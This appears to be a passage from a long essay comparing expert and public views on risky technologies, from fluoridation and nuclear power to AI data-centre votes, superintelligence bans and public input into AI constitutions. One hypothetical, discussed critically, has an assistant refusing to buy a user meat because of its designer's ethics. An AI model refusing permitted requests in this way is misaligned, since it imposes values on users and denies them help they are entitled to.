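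The public's forecasts barely differed from the researchers', so ignorance of the likely timetable cannot explain why the public wanted tighter rules. The difference may be partly because 59% of the public thought AI with experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without them, against 46% of researchers. The researchers also had careers at stake. The results provide little evidence about AI policy in general, because few proposals in Congress or the press concern whether AI can feel anything, and the answers are more than two years old.

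Specialists in AI are less united about safety than specialists in fluoridation or GM crops have been. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a one in ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt, but they did not run the survey. A regulator who dismissed public worry about AI as a factual error would have to dismiss many of the field's researchers too.

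### The data-centre votes of 3 November 2026

On the day of the midterm elections, voters in the United States decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the side that wanted to limit building won 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists the measures for Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections.

| Kind of measure | Number | Where | Result |
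|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Ban with exceptions, or on large data centres only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Zoning rules for areas that had none | 2 | Ohio | Approved |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Ohio | Approved |
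| Permission to build on particular land | 5 | Ohio (4), Nevada | Defeated |
| A village's terms for negotiating with a data-centre company | 1 | Ohio | Defeated |
| Non-binding statement against data centres | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Non-binding statement in favour | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Defeated |
| Review of certain developments, including data centres | 1 | North Dakota | Defeated |

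Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding. Voters chose the restrictive side in 31 of the other 32, whether that required a yes or a no, so a tendency to vote yes cannot explain the result. The voter-approval rule in Grove City, Ohio, gives residents the same kind of power over large developments that Oregon's voters have over nuclear plants.

But these places were not a random sample of American towns. More than half the contests were in Ohio, four of them in Wilmington. Many got onto the ballot because opponents had already organised, much as fluoridation referendums did.

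National polls confirm that opposition is common, but they differ on how common. In March 2026 Quinnipiac found 65% opposed to an AI data centre in their community, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*. YouGov (2026) found 60% opposed around the start of June. A survey conducted by the research firm SSRS for the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March found 49% opposed, 21% in favour and 30% neutral. One likely reason for the lower figure is that people with no strong view could call themselves neutral.

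### What a vote on a building can express

Opponents in the Quinnipiac poll mostly cited their own bills and resources, with 72% mentioning electricity costs and 64% water use. The ballot measures reflect similar concerns. Grove City's rule covers any development that exceeds 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Wilmington's voters refused to turn residential land over to industry. In Perry, Ohio, voters demanded financial guarantees from companies that want tax breaks, which suggests they doubted the companies would keep their promises.

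None of these concerns depends on what the computers do. A data centre storing holiday photographs could use as much land and water as one running AI, and Grove City's limits would apply equally to a large factory. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can object to higher electricity bills, and someone who fears superintelligence might accept a local data centre because refusing it would only send the company to the next county. Forty local results are therefore weak evidence of what voters think about AI itself, though they are strong evidence that many communities do not think they are getting a fair deal from the companies that build data centres.

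General hostility to AI may still have added votes against data centres. The ballots could affect AI more than the polls have, because a company can ignore a survey but not a town's ban on building. If enough places with cheap power and spare land refuse, developers will have to pay more for computing or move it abroad. Residents would then have slowed AI somewhat by voting on data centres, without being asked about AI itself.

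### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely and kept under control, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

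The second condition gives the public a veto, so the ban would stay in place while the public objected, even if scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe. Majority support would not be enough to lift the ban without that scientific agreement. The argument for including the public is that everyone would bear the risk, including people who have never used an AI system. Scientists can estimate the chance of losing control of a machine, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should have to accept.

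The statement does not define "strong public buy-in". It gives no percentage and does not specify whether polls, parliaments or a referendum would measure it, or in which countries. Without a rule, each side could claim public support, as both sides did after Sweden's nuclear referendum. The condition would also need some protection from advertising, since companies with trillions of dollars at stake could spend heavily on persuasion.

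Opponents of a ban most often object that it would let China win. Fortune reports that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development for this reason. Scher and colleagues partly agree, estimating that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They therefore propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would forbid training any AI system with more than 10^24 computing operations, slightly below the scale the Chinese company DeepSeek used for R1. Inspectors would track the specialised chips needed for larger training runs. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, that it would create some risk of authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

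In polls, Americans care about competition with China, but most do not put it ahead of caution. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten called keeping AI under human control a highly important aim of government AI policy, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press she did not see why China's doing something meant "we have to do it". That is a value judgement, and the public is entitled to make it. But a poll of American adults cannot establish whether China would in fact keep building or whether inspectors could catch a secret project.

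A more troubling objection is that the ban might never end. Scientists have not reached consensus on much easier questions about AI, and even if they did reach it here, the public might still say no. Every year of delay would also postpone whatever medicines or cheap energy superintelligence could provide, and a poll cannot identify the people who would have benefited. Supporters of the statement can reply that humanity could recover from a lost decade but not from extinction. The strength of that reply depends on how likely extinction is, which is again a scientific question.

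### The antitrust suit

A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, so companies that wanted to follow public opinion would find it easier to slow down together. American competition law makes this hard. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could talk about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

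The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, because rival executives who express the same opinion in public have not made one. If they can show it, good intentions may not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding among engineers and refused to consider their argument that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

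The law protects companies that jointly ask the government to regulate them, even if the regulation would reduce competition. Developers who believe the public wants a slowdown therefore take less legal risk by lobbying for a binding rule than by privately agreeing to slow down. But the suit may discourage even public statements, because a company's lawyers will not want its interviews quoted in a complaint.

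### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

A developer acting alone can still ask the public how its products should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", Anthropic's term for the list of principles it trains its models to follow. Using Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote, the participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. This produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes.

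Anthropic kept the statements that won broad agreement in both opinion groups and left out those that divided them, including one that AI should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. About half of the list overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The company then trained one small model on the public's list and another on its own constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias.

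The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, on respecting the rights of disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. For the much longer constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic's own staff wrote the text, with comments from outside specialists.

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of consulting the public, and said from the start that the results would not bind it for the time being. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to contentious requests. It found that their rankings mostly agreed with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Where the two differed, OpenAI reworded some passages and rejected other changes, including one that would have allowed political messages tailored to particular audiences.

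Critics object that the companies chose the questions, the participants and the method, then decided which answers to accept. Both exercises covered how a chatbot should talk, but not whether the companies should build more powerful ones or how fast, which national polls show people care about. On Arnstein's ladder these exercises are consultation, because nobody outside the companies can make them follow the results.

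The companies still have a reasonable case. A thousand people notice things that a few dozen employees miss, as the principle on disability shows. Few people would want legislators to write rules for how a chatbot discusses abortion, and a company that is legally responsible for its product cannot easily let a panel make the final decisions about it. OpenAI's refusal on political messages was probably wise, since participants who liked a tailored message had no need to consider what millions of such messages might do to an election. But this defence applies only to questions about how a product should respond to its users, and gives no reason to keep the public out of decisions about risks that fall on everyone.

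### Do a model's values coerce its users?

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether the public has any right to choose an AI model's values. They compare letting the people affected decide with leaving the choice to experts in ethics. They start from the premise that reasonable people disagree about right and wrong, so nobody can justify a model's values by proving them correct. If those values need a justification, a fair vote might provide it.

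They conclude that the most promising reason to think so is coercion. Imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy you meat because its designer thinks eating meat is wrong. The designer is then limiting what you can do according to values you do not share. For this to justify democratic control, Steingrüber and Baum argue, four things must be true:

1. A model's values can really coerce its users.
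2. The coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure would justify it.
4. Experts could not prevent or justify it in some other way.

The first condition often fails. If you can use a different assistant or walk to the butcher, the assistant coerces you no more than a vegan supermarket does. It becomes coercive only when people cannot realistically shop without it. Steingrüber and Baum therefore suggest that governments could prevent coercion without a vote on anyone's values, by making sure that several models with different values are available.

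That remedy suits the present market for chatbots, where customers can switch in a minute. It works less well if all the leading models refuse the same things, because customers then have no alternative. It also conflicts with safety in some cases. A rule against helping people make biological weapons is useless if one popular model ignores it, so the rule has to apply to every model. It is better for an elected legislature to write such a rule than for four companies to do so in parallel.

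The third condition is also doubtful. Anthropic's exercise dropped the most divisive statements, so its public constitution offered the least guidance where users were most likely to feel that someone else's values had been forced on them. Steingrüber and Baum foresee that a divided public may agree on too little to guide a model. If a bare majority decided instead, the minority would face the same refusals as before. People who lose a fair vote may have more reason to accept the result, but only if they had a vote, and Anthropic's exercise excluded everyone outside the United States.

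On the fourth condition, Steingrüber and Baum suggest that experts could use a rule for acting under moral uncertainty that weights each moral view by how likely it is to be correct. Suppose designers think there is a 70% chance that buying meat is harmless and worth 1 point to the customer, and a 30% chance that it is a serious wrong, scored at −5. The expected value of helping is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so the assistant refuses, even though its designers think buying meat is probably fine. The customer could reasonably ask who chose the 5. The rule makes the experts' reasoning easier to inspect, but it does not remove the complaint because the result still depends on their numbers.

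Besides coercion, Steingrüber and Baum consider whether democratic control could be justified because people know their own interests better than experts do. This argument would support public input even where users could easily switch. They ultimately favour a mixture of expert judgement and public participation, with safeguards against monopoly.

Their argument concerns people who can't do something because of a model's values. It does not cover a job applicant rejected by an employer's AI, since the employer chose the model and the applicant cannot switch. It also does not cover Theusch, whose job is at risk however well the trucks drive, or anyone an uncontrollable superintelligence might kill. More choice among chatbots would not help these people, who have a claim to a say because others are imposing risks on them.

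## Why the public and the experts disagreed

The truck driver Ron Theusch could accept everything engineers say about self-driving trucks and still object to losing his job to them. In other cases the disagreement came mainly from a factual error, from distrust, or from specialists answering a narrower question than the one the public was asking. These causes overlap, and ballots do not record motives, so the last column is a judgement about which mattered most in each case.

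| Case | Expert view | Lay view | Main source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water fluoridation | Dental bodies call it safe and good for teeth, though estimates of the benefit have shrunk | American voters rejected it in most early referendums | Distrust: voters heard rival experts and doubted officials; some objected to compulsion whatever the evidence |
| Nuclear power | Large accidents are very rare, and coal does more harm | Majorities opposed it after accidents; support has since grown | Value judgement about catastrophes, with errors of fact about their size |
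| South Korean panel | Nuclear specialists wanted to finish two reactors and opposed the phase-out | After study, 59.5% wanted to finish them and 53.2% to reduce nuclear power in the long run | Value judgement about safety and electricity supply |
| GM crops | Reviews found no persuasive evidence of harm | 37% of Americans thought GM food safe; Europeans were warier of growing the crops | Error of fact about food safety, reinforced by distrust |
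| Embryonic stem cells | Other cells could not yet do the same job | Most Americans approved, and a large minority objected strongly | Value judgement about the embryo |
| Artificial intelligence | Researchers disagree about the danger | Most Americans want slower development | Distrust of companies and a value judgement about imposed risk; the facts are unsettled |

An error of fact was the main cause of disagreement only for GM crops, and even that is open to argument. Experts often answered a narrower question than the public was asking, but this was never the main cause because it usually made another disagreement worse. British scientists measured weeds in fields of GM crops while many people were worrying about contamination and long-term health. Dentists in Portland could describe what fluoride did for teeth, but voters were also judging how the council had behaved.

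### Two meanings of "risk"

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein found that lay people and specialists could use the word "risk" for different things. They asked 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 students, 25 members of a business and professional club, and 15 professional risk assessors to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and scaled the others from there, so a rating of 200 meant 20 times as risky as the least risky item.

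League members and students ranked nuclear power first for risk, the club members ranked it eighth, and the specialists ranked it 20th. But the specialists saw more danger than the lay groups did in X-rays, surgery and swimming. They ranked X-rays seventh, while the League members ranked them 22nd.

The experts' risk ratings followed annual deaths so closely, with a correlation of 0.92, that Slovic and colleagues concluded they took risk to mean annual deaths. Among the lay groups the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.62. Yet League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest death toll of all the items in an average year. They were thinking about disastrous years, in which almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people and more than a quarter expected it to kill at least 100,000.

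The US government's Reactor Safety Study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. The gap between that figure and the public's expectation of 100,000 is partly due to definition, since "prompt" leaves out later cancers. One estimate of Chernobyl's eventual toll that includes them is 27,000, and an expectation of 100,000 still looks like an error. The study's confidence in its own figures was also an error, though a smaller one. Reviewers for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were certain in 1978 that the study had understated its margins of error, but they could not say by how much.

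The groups also rated each hazard on nine qualities, such as whether people faced it voluntarily. Two underlying factors accounted for most of the variation. Slovic (1987) later called them "dread risk" and "unknown risk" in *Perception of risk*, a summary of this research. Dread covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly shared. Unknown hazards are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. The more dread a hazard inspired, the more strictly people wanted it regulated. Nuclear power came at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality, unlike medical X-rays, which also involve radiation.

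None of the nine qualities was related to the specialists' ratings. Whether this reflects well on them depends on the quality. Giving extra weight to catastrophes and imposed risks is a reasonable value judgement, but a hazard being dramatic is no reason to think it is common.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) reported in *Facts vs. Fears* that lay people judged accidents to kill as many Americans as diseases did, although diseases killed about 15 times as many. They attributed this to the "availability heuristic", the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Two newspapers they examined carried three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. This correlation doesn't show whether the newspapers shaped readers' beliefs or catered to their interests.

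Later researchers doubted how general the contrast between experts and lay people was. *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judged risks differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in the more recent ones the groups differed in social background, which itself affects judgements of risk. *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe) points out that only one earlier study had checked accuracy, and that its experts were 15 people from mixed fields. Nuclear power's 20th place in the expert ranking is therefore the average opinion of only 15 people. The direction of the gap is better supported, since scientists were also 20 points more favourable than the public to building reactors in Pew's much larger surveys.

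### How weakly knowledge predicts attitudes

Officials have often assumed that people oppose a technology because they do not understand it, which researchers call the "deficit model". If this were the main explanation, people who knew more science would be much more favourable. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) tested this with 193 national surveys conducted in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. The surveys included short true-or-false quizzes, with statements such as "Lasers work by focusing sound waves". For each survey, Allum and colleagues estimated how strongly quiz scores predicted attitudes among people of the same age, sex and education, then pooled the 499 estimates.

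The overall effect was 0.08. If one person's score is a standard deviation above another's, a wide gap in knowledge, the model expects their attitude to be more favourable by only 0.08 of a standard deviation. The effect varied with the subject:

- For attitudes to science in general, it was 0.14.
- For nuclear power it was about 0.12, not reliably different from the figure for science in general.
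- For GM food it was about 0.03, which Allum and colleagues treat as no relationship. When the quiz covered biology and genetics, the model implies about 0.07.
- For environmental science it was slightly negative.

A noisy quiz makes any relationship look weaker than it is, and holding education constant removes any effect education has through teaching people science. So 0.08 probably understates the full influence of knowledge, but the true figure would have to be several times larger for the deficit model to hold. The link does seem widespread. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries.

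Earlier British work that Allum and colleagues review casts doubt on the idea that teaching people science will remove their objections. People who knew more textbook science were more favourable to science in general but less favourable to research on human embryos. Another British study found that well-informed people held both the most positive and the most negative views of agricultural biotechnology. Learning may make people surer of their opinions without determining what those opinions are.

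These surveys are snapshots, so they cannot show what happens when someone learns more. The psychologist Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues tested this in 2019 by teaching students the science behind GM food over five weeks, and the students became more willing to eat it. Other experiments have found that information about genetic engineering hardened opposition. Who provides the information and how long people spend on it probably matter a good deal.

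### Strong opponents of GM food

Knowledge can be only weakly related to attitudes on average but matter more within a particular group. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019) asked 501 American adults how strongly they opposed GM food, how well they thought they understood it, and whether 15 statements about science were true, including "All plants and animals have DNA". As opposition rose, scores fell and self-rated understanding increased. Among the most extreme opponents, those who scored lowest tended to rate their understanding highest.

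The pattern of stronger opponents knowing less also appeared for gene therapy. In a 2005 European survey on GM food, stronger opponents scored lower on knowledge in 20 of 25 countries, although the link was too weak to be statistically reliable in Fernbach and colleagues' own French and German samples. The pattern did not hold for climate change, where liberals and conservatives were far apart and people seemed to follow their political side whatever they knew. A 2022 follow-up by the same group found the pattern across seven scientific issues taken together.

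Extreme opponents know the least only on average. By the researchers' statistics for their American sample, quiz scores account for only about 4% of the variation in opposition, and many strong opponents did well while many supporters did badly. The quiz also tested general science, including five questions on genetics, and did not cover cross-pollination, seed prices or herbicides, which concern some opponents. The researchers did check whether opponents were thinking of food safety. In a further online sample of 537 people, 73% gave it as their main concern, and extreme opponents were more likely than moderates to do so. That is the best evidence for calling the American dispute mainly one of fact.

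*Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) reports that 64% of a sample matched to the American population by sex, age and income opposed genetic modification. Of these opponents, 71% agreed that it should be prohibited no matter how small the risks or great the benefits. These "absolutists" were more easily disgusted than other respondents, both in general and by the idea of eating GM food. If their answers reflected their views, even a perfect safety record would not change their minds.

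The same psychologists, Inbar, Scott and Rozin, later found even higher shares in France and Germany. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, their survey of 1,599 people, classed 93% of French opponents and 87% of German ones as absolute opponents.

Other psychologists doubted that respondents meant what they ticked. Gray and Schein, in *No Absolutism Here* (2016), reanalysed the American data and found that perceived harm explained absolutists' moral judgements 30 times as well as disgust did. On their account, "absolute" opponents think GM food is dangerous and agree with a strongly worded statement because they lose nothing by doing so. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2016) called these objections "Theoretically and Statistically Faulty" in the title of their reply. Another team argued that the survey had measured disgust badly and that worry and suspicion were more common than disgust.

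The critics seem right that disgust is a doubtful explanation. It is harder to say whether most opponents would accept a GM food they believed harmless, because few of them have ever believed one was. Even absolute opponents can be persuaded, though. In a 2019 talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, Inbar and colleagues reported that opposition responded to arguments that answered people's moral objections. Someone who will not give up a principle for cheaper tomatoes may still be persuaded that the principle does not apply.

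### Worldviews and the choice of whom to believe

Most people cannot check a toxicologist's work, so they have to decide whom to believe. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that their values affect this choice. He and his colleagues place people on two scales. The scale from individualist to communitarian measures how far a person wants society to solve problems collectively. The scale from hierarchical to egalitarian measures how far a person accepts differences of rank and authority.

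In an experiment published in 2011, Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman asked 1,500 American adults whether an invented scientist, described as having a doctorate and a post at a leading university, was a knowledgeable and credible expert. The qualifications stayed the same, but the views attributed to the scientist varied. When the scientist called climate change an established danger, egalitarian communitarians were over 70 percentage points more likely than hierarchical individualists to recognise an expert. When the scientist called the evidence unsettled, the gap reversed and exceeded 50 points. The differences were smaller for a scientist who wrote about burying nuclear waste. People on both sides could therefore sincerely say that they followed the experts.

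A later experiment tested whether ability with numbers protects people from this bias. Participants interpreted a table of results. When the table concerned a skin cream, fewer than half got it right, and more numerate people did better. When the same kind of table concerned gun control, numeracy helped people mainly if the correct answer suited their politics. The gun control finding has not held up well. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand repeated the test on a large random sample of Americans and found no link between numerical ability and the strength of political bias.

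Climate research supports the broader claim about values. *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change* (Hornsey, Harris and colleagues, 2016) combined 25 polls and 171 academic studies from 56 countries. Values, ideology and political allegiance predicted belief much better than education or how much people thought they knew did.

Worldviews explain the six disputes less well. American liberals and conservatives oppose GM food about equally, and majorities of both Democrats and Republicans think AI is developing too fast. Worldviews better explain Taiwan's argument over nuclear power, on which the two main parties have taken opposite sides since the 1980s.

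Kahan's *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* uses this research to reinterpret public fear. Many psychologists treat an emotional reaction as a quick and error-prone substitute for weighing costs and benefits. Kahan sees it as a judgement about what accepting a danger would imply about one's society. Both descriptions can be true of the same person. An Austrian who voted against Zwentendorf might have overestimated the chance of a meltdown and also resented the state for building the plant before asking voters. Better statistics could correct the estimate but would not remove the resentment.

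### Errors and interests among experts

The habits that mislead lay people also affect specialists once they go beyond their data. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. If the ranges had been as reliable as the engineers thought, and their errors independent, all seven would miss about once in 128 tries. The engineers of the Teton Dam in Idaho were certain they had solved the problems that arose during construction, but the dam collapsed in 1976.

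Specialists' beliefs also vary with where they work. In 1992 Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic reported a survey of American toxicologists, in which industry employees considered chemicals more benign than academics and government employees did. A year later Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith published a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear power and its waste. Respondents at universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those who worked for federal bodies or private laboratories or as business consultants. Life scientists were also more worried than physicists, chemists and engineers.

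As with the Vioxx advisers, neither survey shows that employers changed anyone's mind, and industry scientists may know their own products better. But a government that consults only nuclear engineers will hear less concern about reactors than one that also consults biologists, even if no one says anything false.

Lay people sometimes know facts that specialists don't. The best-known example is the Cumbrian sheep farmers whom the sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed after the Chernobyl accident. Rain had washed radioactive caesium onto the hills of north-west England in May 1986. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there, and officials expected the contamination to fall within about three weeks. It did not, and the last restrictions stayed in place until 2012.

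The scientists had relied on studies of clay soils, which bind caesium and keep it from plants. Cumbria's hills are acid peat, where grass keeps taking it up. Other scientists corrected the mistake. The farmers did not know the chemistry, but they knew their animals. When researchers fenced sheep into plots to test whether spreading a clay mineral would reduce contamination, farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the hills would lose condition in pens and spoil the results. The researchers later abandoned the trial for much the same reason. Officials also advised keeping lambs on the valley grass for longer, which would have used up the winter feed.

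Many farmers suspected that some of the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Officials insisted it was from Chernobyl, then conceded that about half had come from other sources, including old weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers had little evidence about the isotopes but good reason to distrust the officials' confidence.

Wynne's evidence comes from interviews in one district and does not show that lay people generally know better than experts. The farmers were reliable about things they dealt with every day, as the workers at the Comanche Peak reactor were about its pipe supports. Few people have that kind of experience with superintelligence or stem cell lines.

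### Causes of a belief and evidence for it

Explaining why someone holds a view does not show that the view is false. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, opened in American cinemas on 16 March 1979, and its vivid story must have made some viewers more afraid of reactors. A fictional film is poor evidence about reactor safety, but the kind of accident they feared was possible. Twelve days after the film opened, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted.

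If a toxicologist works for a chemical company, that is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't make the company's chemicals dangerous. The psychology of risk doesn't supply a neutral standard of correctness either. Slovic and colleagues compared risk ratings with annual deaths and could show that the experts' ratings were closer to the death figures, but not that "risk" ought to mean annual deaths.

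A belief is weaker evidence when people hold it for a bad reason. If thousands of people fear GM food because they saw the same alarming headline, their fear is no more evidence of danger than the headline alone. Field trials or health records are needed to find out whether they are wrong. In Cumbria, officials learned that the three-week forecast was mistaken when they measured radioactivity in the sheep, and the readings would have been the same however the farmers felt about the ministry.

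## Should experts or citizens decide? The arguments on each side

Officials in Cumbria could check their forecast against a radiation meter, but no instrument measures how much a harm ought to count. A hypothetical case helps separate the forecast from the judgment about harm. A company wants to build a plant that would yield 20 million a year, and an accident there would cost 50 billion. Experts put the chance of an accident at 1 in 100,000 a year. Multiplying the chance by the cost gives an expected loss of 0.5 million a year, so they recommend building.

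Two sets of residents oppose the plant. The *mistaken residents* put the chance at 1 in 1,000. The *cautious residents* accept the experts' figure but count an irreversible loss as a hundred times worse than its price.

| | Yearly chance of an accident | Weight on the loss | Expected loss per year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.5 million | Build |
| Mistaken residents | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 50 million | Refuse |
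| Cautious residents | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 50 million | Refuse |

Both sets of residents compare a loss of 50 million with a gain of 20 million, so a poll would show them as equally opposed. But the mistaken residents would support the plant if they came to think the chance was below 1 in 2,500. The cautious residents already accept the experts' figure for the chance. At that figure, any weight above 40 is enough for them to refuse, so they would still refuse if they halved their weight. We assume for now that the experts' figure is right.

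### Sunstein on actual risk

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the best-known argument for overruling the mistaken residents. In his 2002 essay *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein concluded that people make many errors about danger and that "what matters, most of the time, is actual risk, not perceived risk". His 2005 book *Laws of Fear* describes the habits behind these errors. People rely on the availability heuristic, and they fix on the worst case and ignore how unlikely it is. They dislike losing what they already have, and they trust nature more than things people make. They also overlook how removing one risk can create another, as happened when coal plants replaced German reactors.

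Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* criticises the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. Since acting and not acting both carry risks, applying the principle evenly would mean forbidding both building a plant and refusing to build it. The book instead proposes a narrow rule against catastrophe for the most serious risks, close attention to costs and benefits, and "libertarian paternalism", which means steering people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Specialists protected from political pressure would do the calculations.

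Sunstein argued that officials in a democracy should respond to people's values but should not write their factual errors into law. On this view, the government should approve the plant over the mistaken residents' objections and explain why. The cautious residents have made no factual error, so officials would have to take seriously the weight they give to a possible disaster, and a rule against catastrophe might even support that weight.

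Cost–benefit analysis normally adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them, so it can miss the objections of people who have made no error and given nothing unusual weight. Suppose the people near the plant get 1% of its benefits, or 0.2 million a year, and would bear the whole cost of an accident. Their expected loss is 0.5 million even at the experts' figure, so the plant would leave them worse off although its total benefits exceed its total costs. The company could easily afford to make up the difference, but the plant passes the analysis whether or not it does.

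A review of Sunstein's earlier book *Risk and Reason*, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, argues that to defend expert calculation he has to show that the experts are right as well as that the public is wrong. It quotes his remark that it "remains unproven" that chemical waste at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State, ever posed significant risks to anyone. An unproven danger may still exist, so a policy that relied on this remark would also need a view about who should get the benefit of the doubt.

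### When a fear expresses a value

Sunstein's position works only if officials can separate people's errors from their values. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) argued that this is hard because people form beliefs about danger that fit their idea of a good society. Some scholars treat ordinary people as "rational weighers", who balance risks and benefits sensibly, and Sunstein treats them as "irrational weighers", who try to but fail. Kahan and colleagues see them as "cultural evaluators", who judge a risky activity by what accepting it would mean for the way they want to live.

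Suppose the mistaken residents arrived at their estimate of 1 in 1,000 because they resent a distant company's power over their town. An agency that corrects the estimate also discards the resentment, which expressed a view about who should run the town. Kahan and colleagues conclude that expert cost–benefit analysis protects the law from factual error but also cuts it off from ordinary people's views of a good society.

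Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, answered that this tendency is a product of limited rationality. He argued that a factual belief distorted by moral commitments is still wrong, and that a democracy has no duty to act on it. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, responded that worldviews affect experts' judgements of risk too. They thought a commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing lay judgements as failures of reasoning.

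Sunstein has the stronger argument about the risk estimate, because resenting a company is no reason to think its plant is a hundred times more likely to fail. The resentment deserves a separate response, such as local ownership or a seat on the safety board, like the one Juanita Ellis's group won at Comanche Peak. But Kahan and colleagues are right that officials who only correct the public's estimate will never learn that they owe people that response.

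Kahan and colleagues also offered a surprising defence of Sunstein. If disputes over risk are about whose way of life the law should endorse, arguing over costs and benefits instead may keep the peace. In *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (Balkinization, 2005), Kahan compared this with criminal law, where people argue about deterrence partly to avoid a fight over morals. But this advantage would last only while the losers believed the dispute was about the figures, and the cautious residents, who accept the figures, would know it was not.

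Kahan later returned to the debate in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), criticising Sunstein's hope that expert agencies would replace the public's quick reactions with slow, effortful reasoning. Kahan had evidence that such reasoning can make political bias worse, but a larger test did not reproduce the finding, which weakens this part of the case against Sunstein.

### A right to competent decisions

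In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) starts from what people can demand of those who have power over them. He imagines three juries. One convicts a defendant without having followed the trial, another relies on wishful thinking and conspiracy theories, and a third convicts because the defendant is a Muslim. Brennan argues that nobody has a duty to accept such a verdict, even if it happens to be correct. He adds that a doctor who chose a drug by consulting a witch doctor would also do wrong, even if the drug worked.

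Brennan draws the "competence principle" from these cases. He argues that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through a decision made by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body. He says the same of decisions that a generally competent body makes badly. Governments constantly make decisions with these stakes and voters choose who governs, so Brennan applies the principle to voters too. He proposes a moderate form of "epistocracy", a system in which the law requires those who hold power to be knowledgeable. For example, citizens might have to pass an exam before they could vote.

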